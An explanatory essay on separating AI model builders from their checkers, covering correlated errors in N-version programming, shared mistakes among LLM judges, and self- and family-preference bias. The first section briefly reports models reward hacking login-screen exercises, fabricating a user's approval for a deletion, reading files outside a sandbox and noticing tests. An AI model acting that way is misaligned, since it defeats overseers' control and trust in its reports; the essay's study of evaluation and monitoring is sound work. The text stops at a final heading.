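# Separating those who build AI models from those who check them

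## Where models are checked, and what independence can mean

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies run most of the tests on their own models and use the results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Outside researchers, government institutes and specialist firms also test the models, usually by arrangement with the company and for a limited time.

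The *builder* of a model is the team or system that trains it or produces its training data. The *checker* is the team or system that evaluates, grades, attacks or reviews it. AI models now do part of both jobs. Calls for independent checkers are common, but "independent" can mean several things. A checker may run on a different model, have information the builder lacks, be paid by someone else, or have the power to stop a release. It can easily have one of these kinds of independence without the others.

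### From training data to daily use

A language model first learns to predict text, which requires a lot of data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of this text comes from the public web, and some comes from other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra. More specialised models, some from other firms, may generate examples for purposes that include safety and evaluation. Vendors and experienced professionals also add material. Checking at this step mostly means filtering out duplicates, poor-quality pages and illegal content, and some of the filters are themselves models. So one company gathers the data, uses its older models to generate part of it, and decides what to remove.

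The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be an ordinary program, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. It can also be a *reward model*, which engineers train to score outputs, often using people's choices between two answers, so that its scores can train another model. A third option is a *judge model*, a language model that grades the outputs of models, typically by following written instructions. Companies also use judge models outside training, just to measure models. A scorer used in training both checks the new model and helps build it, because the model learns to do whatever earns a high score.

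Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (also sold with stricter safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1) describes flawed scoring in the model's training. Some computer-use exercises opened on a login screen and supplied no password, and the scoring favoured attempts that guessed one. Staff noticed this fairly early in the run by reading through attempts. A fuller audit then found that about half of the computer-use exercises rewarded shortcuts or made them possible. Anthropic had tested the exercises beforehand, but with older, weaker models that could not find some of the shortcuts, and it had not rechecked the oldest exercises after improving its methods.

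Engineers also run formal tests before training ends, using saved snapshots of the unfinished model. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read training episodes and flag the ones in which Mythos 5.1 cheated. For a broader audit, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model put Mythos 5.1 into invented situations and a judge model scored its behaviour. People wrote most of the scenarios, but the investigators were Claude Mythos 5, the previous model in the line, and a variant of it. Mythos 5 was also the judge. These are *same-family models*, meaning that they come from one developer or share one base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. GPT-5.4 Thinking read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and looked for signs that Astra was reasoning about how it would be graded.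 GPT-5.4 was also one of the models that supplied Astra's training data.

Both companies try to keep some of their tests separate from training. Anthropic states that, except where noted, its alignment tests share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios with the training exercises. OpenAI built several tests only after Astra had finished training. A strict *held-out check* also requires that the builder never use the results to train or select the model. Anthropic tests continuously through the later stages of training, and a team that sees a bad result partway through has good reason to act on it.

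*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Much of it is now automated. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and it trains new models to resist such attacks. An attacker used this way helps build the model as well as test it, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had produced no training data. *External evaluators*, people or organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its claims, also do red-teaming. Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, tested both Astra and Claude, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research tested Astra.

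When deciding on release, Anthropic measures its models against its own Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI against its own Preparedness Framework, so each company applies a standard it wrote. OpenAI also requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them widely. Anthropic reports that it ran most evaluations in-house and that input from outsiders contributes to its launch decision, but the company makes that decision itself. It can decide against a general release, as it did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of the jump in the model's capabilities.

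Companies explain these decisions in two kinds of document, in which they describe their own models. A *system card* is a technical report that accompanies a new model and sets out its abilities, test results and safeguards. A *risk report* is a developer's argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's risk report covers all its models, and each system card then states how the new model changes that argument. In the September card, for instance, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, a shorter risk report, has a section on whether training might have contaminated the evidence.

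Software monitors what a model does, both inside the company before release and after release. OpenAI monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, and its internal system pages staff who can stop a job. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. An outside partner discovered that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files beyond its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it was supposed to work. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed this case and other recent ones that external evaluators caught.

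### Four ways to depend on a builder

A checker can depend on a builder through origin, information, interest or authority. The examples below are invented.

A checker and the model it checks have a *shared origin* when they come from the same model, data or training. They then tend to make the same errors. Suppose a company has model A write worked exercises about dates. A wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year because it counts every fourth year as one. The company trains model B on the exercises and then has A grade B. B's answers include 29 February 1900, A marks them all correct, and the company records a perfect score. Grading with more copies of A would not catch the error, but checking the answers against a printed calendar would.

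*Shared information* arises when the builder trains the model using information from the checker. For example, a charity that takes no money from AI companies and uses no AI might write 200 prompts that trick a model into revealing a private address, and send them to the developer. The developer trains the model until it refuses all 200. The charity runs the same prompts again and announces that the problem is gone, but a user who asks in Portuguese still gets the address. Neither the charity nor the developer did anything wrong, since the point of finding faults is to fix them. But the 200 prompts no longer measure much, and the charity needs new ones that the developer has never seen.

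Pay, careers and friendships create *shared interest* between checkers and developers. For example, a small testing firm might earn 70% of its income from one developer. A week before the contract is due for renewal, an analyst at the firm gets a result that could be a serious flaw in the model or a glitch in the test. She reports it as a glitch. Nobody pressured her, and she may be right, but with another client she would have asked for more time.

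Under *shared authority*, the builder can overrule or ignore the checker. For example, a company's safety reviewers might design their own tests, keep them secret from the training team and have secure jobs. They find a real problem and recommend delaying the release by two weeks. The executive responsible for the product, who is also the reviewers' boss, reads their memo and releases the model without the delay.

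A remedy for one kind of dependence may do nothing for another. If a company replaces its own judge model with a rival's, it reduces shared origin, though probably not to zero, since rival models learn from much of the same public web. The company can still train on the new judge's scores or ignore them. Fresh tests address shared information but don't change the analyst's contract. A regulator may have the authority to block a release, but if it relies on the developer's judge model for evidence, it inherits that model's errors.

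### What distance costs

All of this favours keeping the checker well separated from the builder. But a more separate checker may know less, have less access and start later.

Apollo Research's work on Astra shows each of these limits. According to OpenAI, Apollo had three days with a near-final version, including two days of high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible. It could not see the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was short and partly because Astra often remarked that it was being tested. A team in that position would have had little chance of noticing something like Anthropic's login screens, which employees found because they were reading training attempts during the run.

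For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would be hard for a small outside organisation to provide. A check with little access can still lend a company credibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

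At the other extreme, Anthropic experimented with a checker with a great deal of access and very little independence. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, along with access to many of the company's internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft matched what staff were discussing. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted, among other reservations, that the published list of blind spots omitted some gaps that staff had identified. A reader with only the finished document could not have found that out. But the reviewer came from the same family as the model under review, and Anthropic wrote its instructions and controlled whether its verdict would be published. Its approval is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the omissions it listed are more useful because people with the same access can check them.

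An *embedded evaluator* is an external evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The arrangement is meant to give the evaluator an insider's view without an insider's loyalty to the company. Both Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards it in autumn 2026, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

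## When two checkers make the same mistake

In the 1970s, engineers began to propose making critical software safer by having several programmers write the same program without consulting each other. The finished system would run all the versions and use the majority answer. They called this *N-version programming*. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, a majority fails on only about three inputs in a million. Some engineers also wanted to test software by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and treating every answer on which the two agreed as correct, which would save them from working out the right answers by hand. A company relies on much the same reasoning when one model grades another and people look only at the cases where the two differ.

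### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked alone from the same specification. Each wrote a program that decides from radar points whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

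Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together. Combining programs from the two universities would not have solved the problem, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both.

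Many of the shared faults came from geometric details that are easy to get wrong. The program had to detect, for example, when three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student handled only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was at fault. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently still make mistakes in the same places.

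Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, objected that the experiment measured casual classroom programming rather than the disciplined process he recommended. Knight and Leveson replied around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one Avizienis favoured, which had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. They added that they had never called voting useless. In their data, the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average majority of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the majority would have failed on about one. Voting therefore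 helped a great deal, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two differ greatly when the points form a long, flat triangle.

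Changing the agent helped only modestly. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so a majority vote among any three of them would have been correct every time, even though they all came from one developer.

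This was a single specification that has been public for decades, and the models may have learned from the same faulty solutions to it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was about a quarter. The failures overlapped most on boundary cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size.

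### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Code either passes a test or fails it, but two models answering a question can be wrong in different ways. A checker that gives a different wrong answer still signals a problem. Counting how often two models agree is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because two models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on at least 81% of them even if their errors are independent.

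Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to deal with both problems. It applies to multiple-choice questions, where a model assigns a probability to each option. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The next step is to calculate the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate: sometimes both are right, and sometimes both are wrong and happen to land on the same wrong option. Then

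CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and one means complete agreement. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, and always put all their probability on one option. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is about 0.42.

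Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it on this measure, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The effect extends to models from other developers, so it is broader than self-preference, a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other models. The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

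CAPA assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive, but a well-written exam question often has one tempting mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares CAPA with another chance-corrected measure and finds that CAPA comes out higher for this reason. Some of the apparent similarity between two models may therefore come from the questions. The practical problem for someone relying on a second checker is the same either way, because both models pick the tempting answer.

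*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. It takes only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

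Models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 points on Helm, after adjusting for other features. A shared base architecture added almost 8 points on HuggingFace. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, far more than the effect of a shared developer. The same comparison on HuggingFace gave about 5 points. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A buyer who picked them as independent checkers because they had different makers would have gained almost no independence.

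Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A company that uses an older model to grade a new one, without an answer key, can therefore miss some of the new model's improvement as well as some of its errors.

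### How often both models accept a false claim

*False agreement* occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) expresses its frequency in terms of each model's error rate and the correlation between the two models' errors.

Take only the claims that are false. Let p₁ be the share of them that the first model accepts and p₂ the share that the second accepts. If the models err independently, they both accept a share of p₁p₂. Otherwise the overlap differs from p₁p₂ by the covariance of the two errors. The error correlation, ρ, is this covariance divided by the standard deviation of each model's errors, and an event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Multiplying ρ by the two standard deviations gives back the covariance, so the rate of false agreement is

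FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated models would have by chance. The second is the extra overlap from making the same mistakes. This is ordinary probability, so it holds for any two checkers, including people.

In this hypothetical example, the first model accepts 10% of false claims, and a developer is choosing a second model to check it.

| Second model | False claims it accepts | Error correlation with the first | False claims both accept |
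|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated in its errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Using a checker from a different model family removes about a fifth of the shared errors here, while halving the checker's error rate removes about a third. A same-family checker would match the different-family one if it accepted about 6.6% of false claims instead of 10%. However, the formula ignores true claims, so a useless checker that rejected everything would have no false agreement. A fair comparison must account for how readily each model accepts claims.

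Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from five families, on five datasets of claims. They recorded each model's yes-or-no verdict and trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. False agreement was nearly the same, at 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

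An obvious explanation is that the cross-family pairs included worse models. Two of the families had only one model each, and these two were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the correlation was still lower across families, but pairing across families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with the first kind of probe and not at all with the second. The correlation term accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has little effect. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would learn more by testing candidate pairs on claims with known answers than by looking at who made the models.

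Greater accuracy also accounts for almost all of the probes' improvement over written verdicts. When the researchers matched the two methods' rates of yes answers, the first kind of probe reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but the probes' errors were no less correlated than the verdicts' errors.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, reports more benefit from using a second model from a different family. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, signals from the second model exposed errors best when the two models were similar in size and from different families. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a large gap in ability between the models helped more. The two papers are compatible because models from different families can expose some of each other's confident errors and still share many others.

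It is unclear how closely these figures apply to the checks that AI companies run. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, both models judged ready-made claims, not each other's writing. The researchers think errors may be more correlated when one model judges what the other wrote, but they did not test this. The models also gave one-word answers with any reasoning mode switched off. A judge that can reason at length, run code or consult documents may make fewer mistakes, or different ones. The formula would still hold for such a judge, but a company would need to measure the error rates and the correlation again.

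### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. This is a serious limitation because people most want help from models when they can't easily check the answer.

Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must have made a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement must be at least this high.

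In the researchers' worked example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is therefore 6%, but the actual rate of false agreement is 10%.

The floor misses any case in which at least one of the two models accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The worst case is a *shared flip*, in which both models do this and their answers look exactly like those of two models agreeing on the truth. More data of the same kind would not help, because the same recorded answers could be a correct agreement or a shared error, depending on which claim is true. To find a shared flip, a checker needs outside evidence about which claim is true.

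How much false agreement the floor detects also depends on how the models behave. In the study, many models tended to say yes to everything, which made them contradict themselves often. After the researchers corrected for this, the floor detected 30% to 78% of the false agreement in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the floor could show only 2% to 11% to be false. A model trained to answer consistently would contradict itself less and could bring the floor close to zero without becoming more truthful. A high floor is therefore a definite reason not to trust two checkers' agreement, but a low floor is only weak evidence that they are reliable.

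### What nine judges are worth

A natural response is to use more judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

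The calculation of the panel's value uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Averaging several votes reduces random error. If k votes are independent and equally noisy, the variance of their average is the variance of one vote divided by k. If the votes have an average correlation of r, that variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k−1)r. So k correlated votes reduce the noise only as much as this number of independent ones:

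effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

Kohli recorded which items each of the nine judges got wrong and calculated the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The same formula applies when developers average several reward models.

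The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation that used equally accurate but independent judges and allowed for some items being harder than others, the majority was right on about 94%. On two other datasets of the same kind, the best judge beat the panel. But finding the best judge requires an answer key, so in practice a panel still protects against picking a bad judge. Better ways of combining the votes barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

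Some of the overlap may arise because the majority of 100 people is not always right and the models could share a reasonable minority view. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of pairwise comparisons with fixed answers. Kohli also estimated that ten human votes on the main dataset were worth about 5.8. Kohli drew the human votes separately for each item, so this estimate includes the effect of hard items but not of habits that particular people share.

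Choosing judges from different families made little difference in this experiment. The average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's value to 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

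*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports a larger family effect. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. This panel also outperformed each of its members. Some of the difference from Kohli's results probably comes from the make-up of the panel, since two prompts for the same model are more alike than two models from one developer. A company cannot use either set of correlations to predict how its own judges will behave on a different task.

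Shared errors are especially a problem when a company uses a panel of judges to decide which cases a person should review, because it would naturally send people the split votes and let the unanimous ones through. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

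## Model judges that grade their own family

A judge model can also show *family preference*, a tendency to rate outputs from its own model family above equally good outputs from elsewhere. Self-preference is the narrower case in which the outputs are the judge's own. Both matter because companies often use one of their models to grade another, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

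### Separating bias from merit

A judge may usually pick its own answers because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the average scores that ten recent judges gave their own work and other models' work. GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. We can't tell from these raw gaps whether GPT-5.5 is biased or just good at the task, or whether Grok 4.3 is unusually fair or just bad at it.

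One way to find out is to have other judges grade the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open-weight models. In the table, "support" is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counting as half.

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the family's answers from its own judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| The same judge's average support for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
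| **Raw gap (points)** | **+16.0** | **−0.4** |
| Support for the family's answers from the other families' judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| **Corrected gap (points)** | **+7.6** | **+7.6** |

Compared with the other judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family the same amount of extra support. The raw gap makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Across the four families, the raw gap mostly measured how good the answers were, since its correlation with the families' estimated ability was 0.95.

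Since researchers began using model judges, they have suspected them of favouring their own output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one, but had too little data to tell whether this was bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own news summaries, and found that the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them.

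### Three studies that find a preference

Awuni and colleagues isolated family preference by ensuring that no judge graded its own text. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. Judges from all four families favoured answers from their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma), with an average of 6.7.

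Differences in answer length, style and estimated quality did not explain the family preference. Two people also judged 400 of the pairs and agreed on 266, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model didn't shrink the preference either. However, swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's choice of winner in 55% of cases, and in 79% for Gemma. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which cancels out a tendency to pick the first answer but can also hide real family preference.

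In *rubric-based* grading, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list, instead of giving an overall verdict. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges still favour their own answers when the questions are this narrow. They used twelve judges from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. For two of their three benchmarks, a program could determine whether an answer met a criterion. They counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, and divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by its error rate for answers from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

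The first benchmark, IFEval, contains simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significantly above it. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, where the judges predicted whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, the open-weight GPT-oss-120B had 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8.

The figure for GPT-5 is less alarming than it sounds. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so it made few mistakes on anyone's code, and a ratio of two small error rates can be very large. The bugs in its own code may also be subtler than those in weaker models' code. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and zero in the easiest.

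The third benchmark, HealthBench, has medical conversations and more subjective criteria, such as whether the answer communicates well. There the researchers used the majority vote of five models as their reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model by almost 11. The two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

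The study with the most recent models, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), is also medical. It used 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a clinical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. The same eight then ranked all the answers to each question from best to worst, without being shown which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

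On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every model favoured itself, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's ranking of its own answers doesn't reveal its bias without this comparison. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its bias was only 0.97 positions because the other judges also put it first most of the time. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30% of competitors, yet still placed them 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did.

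Part of the 1.22 gap is a by-product of ranking. A judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down, so favouritism among the seven outside judges lowers the comparison rank. If all eight judges are equally biased, this effect accounts for about an eighth of the gap.

The judges in the main experiment did not see the models' names. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding names did not reduce the bias here and may have made it slightly worse. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference (1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions). In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

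The main objection is that the comparison uses other models as its reference, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review. If a judge ranks its own answer higher than seven other models do, the judge may be right and the seven wrong. This is unlikely to explain why all eight judges favour themselves, but it could affect the size of the bias for any one of them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites another clinical study, by Philipp and colleagues, which used physicians as its reference and found that judges favoured sibling models by 6.6 points in the GPT line and 11.5 points in the Gemma line.

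### Two studies that find less

Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and must then choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it can't solve the problem, it may guess, and so pick its own answer about half the time. Many earlier experiments would have counted those choices as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call their remedy an *evaluator quality baseline*. They take a question that the judge got wrong and replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge then compares this answer with the same correct one. Self-preference is the difference between the two results:

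self-preference = (preference for own wrong answer) − (preference for another model's wrong answer)

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% chance of being the better ones. It gave other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so almost none of its apparent bias came from having written the answers. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' 42.7%, a real preference of 19.3 percentage points for its own.

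Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. When they repeated the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own inferior ones. On subjective tasks, however, the researchers relied on other models to judge which answer was better. The baseline could also hide family preference, because if the replacement answer came from another model in the judge's family, any preference for the whole family would cancel out.

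Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models each wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models then chose between these descriptions and ones written by people. The results form a five-by-five grid of authors and judges for each type of item. From each cell, Żatuchin subtracted the general appeal of the author's writing and the judge's general preference for model-written text. If models prefer their own writing in particular, the cells where a model judges its own writing should still be higher than the others.

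The models favored their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In only four of the 15 combinations of author model and item type did the author model favor its own text more than any other judge did, and chance alone would give three. The experiment was large enough to detect a preference of 3.4 points 80% of the time, so it makes a large effect unlikely but can't exclude a small one. The models did share a strong preference for model-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 36% for people. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on his business, but the underlying data are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

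### Why the results differ

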